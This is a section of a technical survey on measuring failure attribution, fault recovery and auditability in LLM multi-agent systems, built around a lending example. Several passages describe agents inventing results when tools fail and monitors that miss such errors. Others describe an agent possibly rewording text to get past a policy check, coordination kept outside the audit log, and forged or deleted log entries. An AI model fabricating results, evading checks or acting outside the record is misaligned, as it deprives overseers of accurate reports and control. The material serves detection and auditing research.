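$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the ideal ranking}}, \qquad \text{DCG} = \sum_{r} \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here $g_r$ is the value of the step that the model puts in position $r$. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short logs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. This is partly right, since those benchmarks count a reasonable alternative as an error, but nDCG can also give a poor ranking a high score. Suppose three experts marked one step, two marked another and one marked a third. A model that ranks these steps in reverse order still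 scores 0.79 when $g_r$ is the number of experts who marked the step. A step that only one expert marked may also be that expert's mistake.

Some failures have more than one cause, even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose system A refuses a qualified applicant after the risk agent wrongly reports an 8% chance of default, above the 5% limit, and the compliance agent wrongly objects. Either error alone would have led to a refusal, so correcting only one doesn't change the outcome. A tester who changes one step at a time will therefore find no decisive error.

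Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, handle such cases by grading responsibility. They look for the smallest set of actions $X$ that would have prevented the outcome if changed together, while holding a set of other actions $W$ as they were. Each action in $X$ then gets the grade

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X| + |W|}$$

For the refused applicant, $X$ contains both errors and $W$ is empty, so the risk and compliance agents each get 1/2. If a third agent had also made an error that was enough for a refusal, each of the three would get 1/3. The grades don't have to add up to 1 because they aren't shares of the blame. Du and Chen also count the absence of a required action as a possible cause, such as a compliance agent never opening the lending policy. A method that can only choose among recorded steps can't identify that omission as the cause.

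### Comparing traces with the same diagnostician

Most of these studies compare diagnosticians on the same traces. To compare how easily failures in systems A and B can be diagnosed, the lender would instead use the same diagnostician on both systems' traces.

A more complete trace can make it much easier to find the step that caused a failure. Chen and colleagues' diagnostician found the right step in 17% of TraceElephant's failures when it saw only the agents' outputs, and in 30% when it also saw each agent's inputs and details such as its configuration. Who&When's logs contain only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. Recording inputs may therefore help the lender as much as buying a better diagnostic tool.

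Comparing scores alone isn't enough, though. Chen and colleagues' diagnostician had almost the same step accuracy on all three of their systems, between 29.6% and 30.8%. But one system repaired software while the other two answered research questions, and their errors occurred at different points. In Magentic-One, the diagnostician found 8% of the errors that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. So a system could look easier to diagnose just because it tends to fail late.

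The lender could avoid this problem by planting the same errors in both systems, on applications that both normally decide correctly. It should spread the errors evenly over all four agents, because if every error were in intake, a rule that always blames intake would be right every time. It should also count only the cases where the error makes both systems fail. Otherwise, a system that corrects its easy errors would be left with the hard ones, and its failures would seem harder to diagnose.

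The diagnostician would then get the traces with nothing marking the planted errors. It should be allowed to reorganize them, since Sonnet 4's results show that a poor layout can make recorded information hard to find. The lender should repeat the test with a second model and a few human engineers, in case the first model suits one system's writing style. If all of them name the right agent much more often for system A, A's traces probably contain better evidence, for instance because its handoffs list the documents behind each claim.

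## Measuring recovery by injecting faults

Planting the same error in systems A and B can also show which still reaches the right decision. In fault injection, testers deliberately introduce an error into a run to see how the system responds. Engineers have long tested hardware and networks this way because rare faults take too long to appear on their own.

### One application with and without a fault

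The tester records a run on an application that the system decides correctly, then repeats the run with the same settings and one fault added at a chosen point. Suppose an applicant earns $4,000 a month, too little for the loan, and both systems correctly refuse it. In the second run, a program changes the income in intake's summary to $8,000. The results might look like this.

| | System A with the fault | System B with the fault |
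|---|---|---|
| Final state | Loan refused, as before | Loan approved and paid out |
| Detection | Compliance reports a mismatch with the payslips three steps after the fault | None |
| Later stages with wrong results | 1 (risk) | 3 (risk, compliance and approval) |
| Extra tokens | 600 | 0 |

System B looks cheaper here only because it never noticed the problem.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and records matching traces of the normal and faulty runs. The tool doesn't yet compare the traces, so the tester has to.

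The tester also has to check that the fault reached the system. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 runs with a fault in a message between agents. Of these, 318 ended before the message was due. They left those runs out because counting them would have mixed ordinary failures with failures to recover.

### Recovery rate, cascade radius and time to detection

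The conditional recovery rate is the share of tasks solved without a fault that the system still solves with one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a test of agents that operate business software, write it as

$$\text{conditional recovery rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

where $C_i$ is 1 if the system solves task $i$ without a fault, and $F_i$ is 1 if it solves the task with the fault. In their main experiment, two small Llama models solved 84% of tasks without a fault and 39% with one. The 39% includes tasks that the models couldn't do anyway. Of the tasks they had solved without a fault, they still solved 47%.

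In the lender example, suppose both systems decide the same 200 applications correctly without a fault. When the income is replaced with a wrong one, A still decides 150 correctly and B decides 80, so their conditional recovery rates are 75% and 40%. With 200 cases, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about five percentage points, so a 35-point gap is convincing evidence that A recovers more often from this fault.

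Some of the lost cases may be unrelated to the fault, however. When Luan and colleagues repeated successful web tasks without changing anything, more than half of the repeats failed. The lender should therefore run the 200 applications a second time without a fault. If A decides 190 correctly this time and B 160, the fault accounts for 40 of A's lost cases and 80 of B's. The other 40 that B lost come from its ordinary inconsistency.

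Cascade radius is the number of later stages that one error corrupts. In the table, it is 1 for system A and 3 for system B. It can reveal damage that doesn't show in the final result. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, every faulty run of one design succeeded, but in 97% of them an agent had accepted wrong or incomplete evidence.

Time to detection is the number of steps, or seconds, between the fault and the first sign in the trace that an agent or program has detected it. An undetected fault has no detection time, so the average covers only detected faults, and a system that catches only obvious faults may look fast. Testers should report the share of undetected faults beside the average.

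The same problem affects recovery rates that count only detected failures, such as the one defined in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026). Suppose system B notices the wrong income in 60 of the 200 cases and decides 54 of those correctly. Its recovery rate is then 90%, though it decided only 80 of the 200 cases correctly. Suresh Babu and Agrawal therefore also report a silent failure rate, the share of completed outputs that are wrong but in which the system detected no problem.

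*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also separates repairing the fault from completing the task. If an agent corrects a badly formatted tool call but loses track of the original request while doing so, the measures record a local success but a failed task.

### Hidden errors in a chain of calculations

OrchestraBench tests recovery on a chain of arithmetic steps where each step uses the previous step's result. Chen and colleagues injected five of the MAST failure modes by changing the prompts, and ran each 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then reworded the same calculation as a loan approval with an intake officer, a risk analyst, a compliance officer and an approval manager.

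| Fault | Still correct, arithmetic | Still correct, loan wording |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| Earlier context contains a wrong value | 0% | 0% |
| Two agents' outputs conflict | 0% | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

The model recovered easily from tool faults because it could do the arithmetic itself. The lender's risk agent has no such substitute if the credit bureau stops responding. The rise from 30% to 40% for ambiguous instructions is a difference of three runs and may be due to chance.

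Retries never repaired the three hidden faults. The faults were still in the prompt, so each new attempt reproduced the error and only delayed its detection. In a further test, Chen and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier value and allowed it to correct anomalies, and it recovered from 67% of the hidden and ambiguous faults. When it was allowed to correct anomalies but did not have that value, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary set-ups. So the model could mostly repair an error when it had a trusted value to compare with, but it rarely found the error alone.

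Suresh Babu and Agrawal also found that the choice of recovery action matters. Their orchestrator infers the likely type of failure and picks an action to match, such as repairing an argument or fetching newer documents. With one recovery attempt allowed for each method, the orchestrator completed 94.0% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for plain retries. But the researchers chose both the faults and the matching remedies, so the advantage may be smaller for unanticipated failures.

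Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain. The average cascade radius for the four faults other than tool failures rose from 0.93 in chains of three steps to 4.67 in chains of seven. This seems to show that errors spread further in larger systems, but the design of the test forces most of the result. Every step depends on the previous one and has no other source for the number, so a wrong value spoils everything after it. In a chain of $d$ steps, that is $d - 2$ later steps. With seven steps, the three hidden faults each corrupted all five, and ambiguous instructions corrupted 3.7 on average:

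$$\frac{5 + 5 + 5 + 3.7}{4} \approx 4.67$$

The error corrupted more steps in longer chains only because those chains had more steps that could go wrong. It corrupted 93% of those steps in both the shortest chain (0.93 of 1) and the longest (4.67 of 5).

Chen and colleagues acknowledge both this limitation and the fact that a single agent carried out all the steps. The test therefore can't show what happens when a later agent has its own source, as system A's compliance agent does when it opens the payslips.

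### Faults in teams of agents

Jia and colleagues injected 15 types of fault into three real agent systems by changing prompts, rewriting outputs or redirecting messages. In one, MetaGPT, agents write software in a fixed order. In another, Table-Critic, agents answer questions about tables, and a judge sends faulty answers back for correction. The study's robustness score is the number of tasks solved with a fault divided by the number solved without one, so it is close to the conditional recovery rate.

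| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| The plan can't be carried out | 44–56% | Above 89% |
| Agents' roles are unclear | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An agent must trust others without checking | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| The user's instructions conflict or are vague | At most 14% | 17–41% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that designs with a correction loop neutralize over 40% of the faults that ruin fixed sequences. A correction loop probably helps, but the two systems did different work, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. A wrong plan may do more damage in programming than in answering a question about a table.

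The low scores for faulty instructions also need careful interpretation. In one of these faults, "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately". An agent that sees only the second version can't know what the user wanted. The best response would be to ask, but an agent scored only on the finished task gets no credit for asking.

Zhou and colleagues' study is a better test of design because it used the same 100 tasks for three agent designs. In the sequential design, a worker sends evidence through a verifier to a deciding agent. In the hierarchical design, the worker sends it to a supervisor, which checks it and decides. The flat design adds a second route to the sequential one, so the worker's evidence also goes straight to the deciding agent. When faults were injected, the flat design completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2%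 for the hierarchical design.

This gap reflects the choice of faults as much as the designs. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment affected the handoff of the worker's evidence. That handoff is the only point where the flat design has a second route, and the injected fault left that route intact. The results for website administration with DeepSeek V4 Flash show how much a fault's position matters.

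| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for work or a tool call | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| A tool's result | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| The worker's evidence | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Losing a tool's result was often harmless because the worker could look again. Zhou and colleagues traced 110 runs with such a loss in the sequential and hierarchical designs. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table of results, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which the worker received no other table failed. After the final handoff, no agent looked again, so only a second route could help. The flat design failed in all 18 runs where a fault corrupted both routes.

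The figures also depend on a strict definition of success, because some tasks required the final answer to include its supporting evidence. In one run, the team gave the correct answer but failed because three fields of evidence were missing. An auditor might also count that run as a failure, but a user who only needed the answer wouldn't.

Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. When part of a message's content was missing, 76% of failures gave no immediate warning, compared with none when the final handoff didn't arrive. Different protections worked for the two problems. In a separate experiment with 106 failures, resending lost messages or ignoring duplicates rescued 68%, while checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32%. No failure was rescued by both.

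An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang et al., 2025), injected errors into the messages of six systems and ranked the designs differently. According to the summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026), hierarchical systems lost the least performance, 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two structures. But the labels cover different designs. Huang et al.'s hierarchical systems include one in which agents debate before a judge, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depends on a single worker. The number of independent routes to the payslips is likely to matter more for the lender than whether its team counts as hierarchical.

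### Actions that change outside systems

A fault is more dangerous when the agent has just changed something outside its own system. Suppose the lender's system orders the bank to pay out $20,000, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the system tries again, it may pay twice, but it can't safely assume the payment went through either, because the order may never have reached the bank.

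UndoBench tests this situation. Sah and colleagues ran each task in pairs with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. They checked the history of changes as well as the final state, because a checker that only looks for a payment can miss a second one. With a rule that repeats failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 81% of tasks without a fault. It still solved 21% of those tasks when confirmations were lost, and 66% of all its runs with a fault contained a duplicate change.

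Recovery depended heavily on when the connection failed. The table shows the combined conditional recovery rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on the four tasks where Sah and colleagues could test a failure at all three moments.

| Recovery rule | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
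| Check the outside system, then decide | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a server recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once. The keys barely helped here because they work only if the server supports them. When Sah and colleagues added support on every server in the full set of 12 tasks, the conditional recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. Most of the difference came from the software around the model, so the lender could gain more from asking its bank about idempotency keys than from buying a stronger model. The test covered only 12 tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other work.

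Preventing duplicates isn't the same as recovering. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a system with several safeguards, then removed them in turn. The safeguards included a ledger, which records each action before the system sends it and again when it is complete, and reconciliation, in which the system checks with the outside service after a crash to see whether the action took effect.

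| Version | Duplicates | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0 of 200 | Recovered in 300 of 300 trials |
| No record of earlier actions and no idempotency keys | 117 of 200 | No recovery procedure |
| No ledger | 0 of 300 | Recovered in 200 of 300 trials; 170 of 170 completed actions had no final record |
| No reconciliation | None | Outcome unknown after 100 of 100 crashes that followed an action |

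Without reconciliation, the lender would never pay twice, but after a crash it wouldn't know whether the applicant had received the money, so someone would have to call the bank. A test that counted only duplicate payments would still give this version a perfect score.

The safeguards slowed the full system to about one seventh of the speed at which the simplest version completed actions. The full system also marked an action as complete only if it could save the evidence, so when Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. These figures are for one program on one computer, and a better implementation might be faster.

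### Tool failures that end in invented results

An agent can also respond to a fault by giving a confident wrong answer. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. They sorted the 2,100 runs with faults by whether the agent answered correctly, stated a wrong or unsupported result, or admitted that it had no result.

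| Agent | Correct | Wrong or unsupported | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |

DeepSeek and Haiku recovered almost equally often, but Haiku gave more than three times as many wrong or unsupported results. If an agent reported that the credit report was unavailable, the lender could assign the case to a person, but if the agent invented a credit score, the lender wouldn't know to do that because nothing would mark the case as a problem.

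Runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer most often when a tool returned only some of the data (38% of runs). When a tool denied access, 15% of runs ended that way, and in 78% the agent gave no result. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call such answers fabrications, but this agent didn't invent anything and only added up the rows it had without accounting for the missing ones.

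They then added a monitor, which compares the answer's figures with the tools' outputs and sends the agent back if they don't match. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56%, and wrong or unsupported ones fell from 17% to 11%. Part of the gain may come from the monitor's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the agents. The monitor would still accept the $32,000 total, because the rows that the agent received do add up to that. It would need the expected number of rows to catch this error.

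### Whether larger models tolerate faults better

In Kaynar and colleagues' results, the larger Llama model recovers more often than the smaller one. But their percentages cover all faulty runs, including tasks the model might have failed even without the fault. A larger model may therefore score higher because it is better at the tasks, not because it handles faults better.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by measuring what share of its normal score a model keeps when tools fail. They compared the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

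Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a 60% drop. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, and excluding those runs increases the average drop to 67%. The larger model didn't keep a greater share of its score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though this difference could be due to chance. Two models from one family are too few to establish a general rule about size.

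Other studies suggest that whether a stronger model is more robust depends on the fault. When MetaGPT's messages contained invented facts, GPT-5 had a robustness score of 45% and the weaker DeepSeek-V3 had 23%, because GPT-5 more often checked the messages it received against the original task. In Table-Critic, GPT-5 did far worse when a prompt told agents to trust each other, apparently because it followed the bad instruction more faithfully.

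A better model can't recover information that never reaches it. In a shared set of Zhou and colleagues' faulty runs, switching models rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat design rescued 19% to 27%. The flat design's advantage depends on where the faults occur, but the small effect of switching models is what one would expect if the deciding agent has no evidence to reason about.

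### Agreement on the best recovery action

To improve recovery, a lender might compare two actions after a failure, such as retrying the step and replacing the agent. Some benchmarks repeat such a comparison and report how often the same action wins. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a high rate can't show whether the winning action works.

In their example, retrying succeeds 90% of the time and replacing the agent 80%. In a second situation, the rates are 20% and 10%. The tester tries both actions in each round and records only which one has succeeded more often so far. The probabilities for one round are as follows.

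| Result of one round | Rates of 90% and 80% | Rates of 20% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only retrying succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Only replacing succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Both succeed | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Both fail | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |

The lead changes only when exactly one action succeeds, and the chances of that are the same in both situations. The record of winners therefore has the same probabilities after any number of rounds, so more testing can't distinguish the two situations. In general, success rates $(p_1, p_2)$ give the same probabilities for the record as $(1 - p_2, 1 - p_1)$.

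Testers can tell the two situations apart by the average success rate of the two actions, which is 85% in one and 15% in the other. They already have this average and only need to report it.

Xu and colleagues found that repeated tests can agree on the best recovery action even when the chosen actions almost always fail. They took 12 failed states from RecoveryBench, a benchmark that restarts agents partway through a failed task, and tried three recovery actions with three GPT-5.6 models. For one of the models, Luna, with one attempt per action, separate rounds agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time. In every case of agreement, all three actions had failed in both rounds and so tied for best. The chosen actions succeeded in 1.4% of new attempts.

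The success rate was very low because the model didn't follow the test's required format in 487 of the 864 attempts, so these results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 recovers in normal use. They still show how a benchmark can count shared failure as stability. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement together with the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the success rate of the chosen action on new attempts, and the average success rate of all actions.

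### How closely injected faults resemble real ones

A recovery rate depends on which faults the tester chose. Iannillo and colleagues tried to make that choice realistic by classifying 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from public MCP projects. They found about 14,800 failures and injected each type of fault in similar proportions. Of the injected faults, 71% are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed outputs and 10% are delays or missing responses. Over 90% are permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone fixes the cause.

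People mostly report problems they notice and can reproduce, so this mix probably contains too many permanent errors and too few brief or silent ones. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call it a stress profile and don't claim it shows how often tools fail in operation.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues examined records of 522 sessions from their company's working financial analysis product, in which critic agents can reject other agents' work and send it back.

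| Result | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Passed every critic the first time | 130 |
| Passed after a critic rejected the code | 337 |
| Passed after a critic rejected a chart | 7 |
| Passed after a critic rejected the final output | 7 |
| Rejected by the user | 41 (7.9%) |

Most of the errors, such as faulty logic or misuse of another program's interface, were in code the agents had just written. In one session, agents extracting data from invoices left out an invoice number, a date and a total. The tables had the right columns but empty cells, much like the partial messages in Zhou and colleagues' study.

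Retries worked far better in these sessions than in OrchestraBench. Here the critic could name the missing field and the agent could change its code, whereas each retry in OrchestraBench used the same corrupted prompt. Tests with permanent faults may therefore underestimate how well a system recovers from its own occasional mistakes. The 41 rejected sessions look more like Jia and colleagues' cases of vague instructions. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that these sessions involved unclear requests, matters of taste and unusual cases that the critics lacked the information to judge.

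These records aren't a complete list of real errors either. The critics may have rejected some good work, and the company couldn't measure how often. Users may also have accepted some wrong analyses, so 92.1%, the share of sessions they didn't reject, isn't an accuracy rate.

Production records give a realistic idea of what recovery costs. In the 392 sessions where the first attempt didn't pass, later attempts used 39% of the credits that customers paid for and 22% of the processing time. The 109 hardest sessions, with at least six extra attempts each, accounted for 68% of the credits spent on recovery. An average cost per recovered task would hide these expensive cases.

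The mix of faults can even change which system looks better. If fault type $f$ makes up a share $w_f$ of real faults, and a system's conditional recovery rate for it is $R_f$, the expected overall rate is

$$R = \sum_f w_f R_f$$

Suppose system A recovers from 95% of explicit errors and 20% of silent ones, while system B recovers from 80% and 60%. If the test contains equal numbers of both, B has the higher overall recovery rate, at 70% against 57.5%. If four fifths of real faults are explicit, A has the higher rate, at 80% against 76%. The lender should publish the rate for each type of fault so that others can apply their own proportions. It may also want to give more weight to costly faults, since one duplicate payment of $20,000 can do more harm than many failed queries.

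## Measuring whether a system can be audited

If the lender's system pays out the same $20,000 loan twice and the lender gets the money back, the bank, the lender's managers or a regulator may still want to know what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. A system can recover well from errors and still leave too little evidence to answer these questions.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed policy and who is responsible if it didn't. This is possible only if the system is auditable, meaning that it leaves enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the examination of that evidence. If the system kept no record of who approved a loan, even excellent auditors can't hold anyone to account for it.

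Their framework starts from the verdict that an auditor has to reach:

$$V = (\text{action}, \text{context}, \text{compliance}, \text{responsibility}, \text{integrity})$$

Each part of the verdict depends on a different kind of evidence, which gives the framework its five dimensions.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that an agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received. |
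| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version. |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow policy? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows which agent called an outside service, but not which agent gave it the task. |
| Evidence integrity | Can we trust the evidence? | Anyone with access to the log can edit it without leaving a sign. |

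### Missing actions and missing phases

Action recoverability has two measures because a log can omit a whole action or just its details. Policy-relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handoffs.

$$\text{action coverage rate} = \frac{\text{policy-relevant actions in the log}}{\text{all policy-relevant actions}}$$

$$\text{record fidelity} = \text{average over logged actions of } \frac{\text{needed fields in the log}}{\text{all needed fields}}$$

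The database query in the table counts fully toward coverage, but its fidelity is low because an auditor would know that the agent opened customer records but not which customers' records they were.

The lender can't calculate the coverage rate from the log alone, because the log doesn't show how many actions it left out. To get the total number of actions, the lender would need a second source, such as the credit bureau's own list of queries or a test environment that counts every call.

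Lifecycle coverage applies to phases of a run, such as a retry, a fallback or a wait for approval. In Nian and colleagues' email example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or reworded the message to get past the check. There are again two measures:

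$$\text{lifecycle phase coverage} = \frac{\text{phases that the log shows}}{\text{all phases in the run}}$$

$$\text{gap burden} = \text{total length of the missing phases}$$

The tester can measure length in steps or in time, as long as they use one unit throughout. If a log omits one phase out of ten, coverage is 90% whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, but the gap burden differs between the two cases.

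A log with no retries is also ambiguous, since either none happened or the system didn't record them. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems could mark the start and end of every phase, but they leave this as an open problem.

### How one missing field can make a policy undecidable

Policy checkability measures whether a program could determine from the log alone that the system followed a rule. It covers only what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The framework doesn't yet cover rules that depend on the meaning of a text, such as "don't reveal anything that could identify the customer".

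For a structural policy there are three possible results: the system complied, the system violated the policy, or the log can't settle it. The main measure is the share of policies that the log can settle:

$$\text{policy decidability rate} = \frac{\text{policies with a result of "complied" or "violated"}}{\text{all policies}}$$

A second measure, audit detection latency, is the time between a violation and when someone could first determine from the log that it occurred. If the lender's agents upload their logs once a night, the latency can be up to a day even when the logs have no missing fields.

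Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about missing fields. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields needed to check policy $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose records could help to check it. If some field $f$ in $F_\pi$ is missing from the record of every step in $S_\pi$, then

$$\pi(\text{log}) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means undecidable. The proof is simple, because a check that needs a field can't run without it. But the consequence is easy to overlook. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, since each new entry lacks the same field.

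Suppose the lender tests systems A and B on its 1,000 past applications, and each application involves five policy-relevant actions: opening the payslips, querying the credit bureau, opening the lending policy, reporting on compliance and making the final decision. That makes 5,000 actions for each system. System A logs 4,900 of them and system B logs 3,500. Both log all 1,000 final decisions.

Every entry should record the time, the actor, the action, the input and the result. B's entries have all five. A's entries do too, except for its final decisions, which show "approved" or "refused" but not who decided.

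| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 4,900 / 5,000 = 98% | 3,500 / 5,000 = 70% |
| Record fidelity | (3,900 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.8) / 4,900 = 96% | 100% |
| Can an auditor check who approved a loan? | No | Yes |

Suppose the lender requires a loan officer, not the approval agent, to approve any loan above $15,000. Despite System A's scores of 98% and 96%, an auditor can't tell from its log whether it followed this rule for even one loan. An auditor can tell from System B's log, but can't answer some other questions from it. For example, if the 1,500 actions System B didn't log include all its credit bureau queries, nobody can check a rule about those queries.

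An auditor may sometimes be able to identify a violation from an incomplete log, even though the proposition defines a policy as decidable only if every needed field is present. If the log shows that the lender paid out a loan an hour before anyone approved it, the lender broke the rule whoever the approver was. But an incomplete log can't prove that a loan complied.

System A's problem is easy to prevent but hard to fix later. The lender may find the missing names elsewhere, for example in the login records of its office software. If no record of them exists, no later analysis can recover them.

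### Tracing an action back to the person who ordered it

Responsibility attribution measures whether the log links an action to everyone in the chain behind it. A payment might lead back from the bank's interface to the approval agent, the orchestrator and finally the loan officer who started the run. The two measures are

$$\text{attribution completeness} = \frac{\text{policy-relevant actions with the full chain in the log}}{\text{all policy-relevant actions}}$$

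$$\text{attribution chain depth} = \text{average number of links recovered per action}$$

System A can score at most 3,900 out of 5,000 (78%) because it didn't record an actor for its 1,000 decisions and didn't log another 100 actions.

A chain can also break in the middle. In Nian and colleagues' example, agent A gives a task to agent B. Agent B picks a skill, a package of instructions and code from another company, and the skill calls a service that returns sensitive data. If the log contains only B's call, B looks solely responsible. Even a complete chain shows only who asked whom to act, so a developer would still need failure attribution methods to find the decisive error.

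Some of the people responsible for a system never appear in its runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which instructions it had and who had approved its release. In many companies this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and other tools. The paper therefore proposes logging each approval, and each exception to the usual controls, as a separate event with the name of the person who made the decision, the reasons, the scope and any conditions.

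Current agent logs seem weakest at recording the permissions behind an action and the connections between agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods usually capture inputs, outputs and running times, but fewer capture either of these. A log can therefore describe in detail what each agent did without showing whether one agent acted on another's instructions or had permission to do so.

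### Protecting the log from changes

The other four dimensions are worth little if someone could have altered the log. Nian and colleagues rank its protection on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | An auditor has no cryptographic way to check that an entry's content is unchanged. |
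| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry depends on the one before | Someone who controls the entire log can rebuild the chain after a change. |
| 3 | Signed: an outsider can verify who wrote an entry | Someone with a valid key can sign a false entry. |

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the previous fingerprint:

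$$h_i = H(\text{entry}_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes the income in entry 2 of a loan's log, $h_2$ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate those fingerprints or cut off the last few entries. To guard against this, the lender can regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outside party, who can then compare it with the log.

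Signing a log shows only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. If the lender stores its logs without protection for six months and then signs them, the signatures can't reveal changes made during those months. An unaltered log can also be inaccurate. If the intake agent misreads an income of $4,000 as $8,000, the signed log preserves the wrong figure.

The framework's last measure, verification cost, is the time needed to check the protection of the whole log. A system counts as auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that its operator sets in advance. Verification cost, detection latency and chain depth are not among the seven. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

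### Signed messages and coordination outside the record

Audita, Du and Chen's system for grading responsibility when a failure has several causes, applies this kind of protection to messages between agents. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states its intended effect. At regular intervals, a recorder combines the messages into a single fingerprint and publishes it. The software vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the same fingerprint, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed.

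One test of Audita used forged log entries to blame an innocent party. The forgeries succeeded in all 450 attempts when entries were unsigned, but never changed the verdict when signatures were used. Audita's design nearly guarantees the signed result, since it ignores any message that fails verification. The unsigned result shows how much an ordinary log depends on the honesty of whoever holds it.

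Deleting entries is harder to counter because Audita can't restore a deleted message. Other messages still cite it, though, so the gap is visible. Audita then reports each party's responsibility as a range that allows for the missing evidence. The range contained the correct value in all 450 deletion tests.

Attackers with valid keys can make an innocent agent a real cause of the harm, for example by causing damage only when that agent has sent a certain message. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, Audita always reported the innocent agent as a cause but never as culpable, because culpability requires the agent itself to have broken one of its duties. Findings of culpability therefore depend on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts of the incidents fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8% of them.

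These results depend on three assumptions: nobody steals a key, the system can repeat its runs exactly, and agents influence each other only through the recorded channel. Du and Chen tested the last assumption by moving 31% of coordination outside the channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, on its scale from 0 to 1, but it did not assign too much responsibility in any of 1,200 simulated cases.

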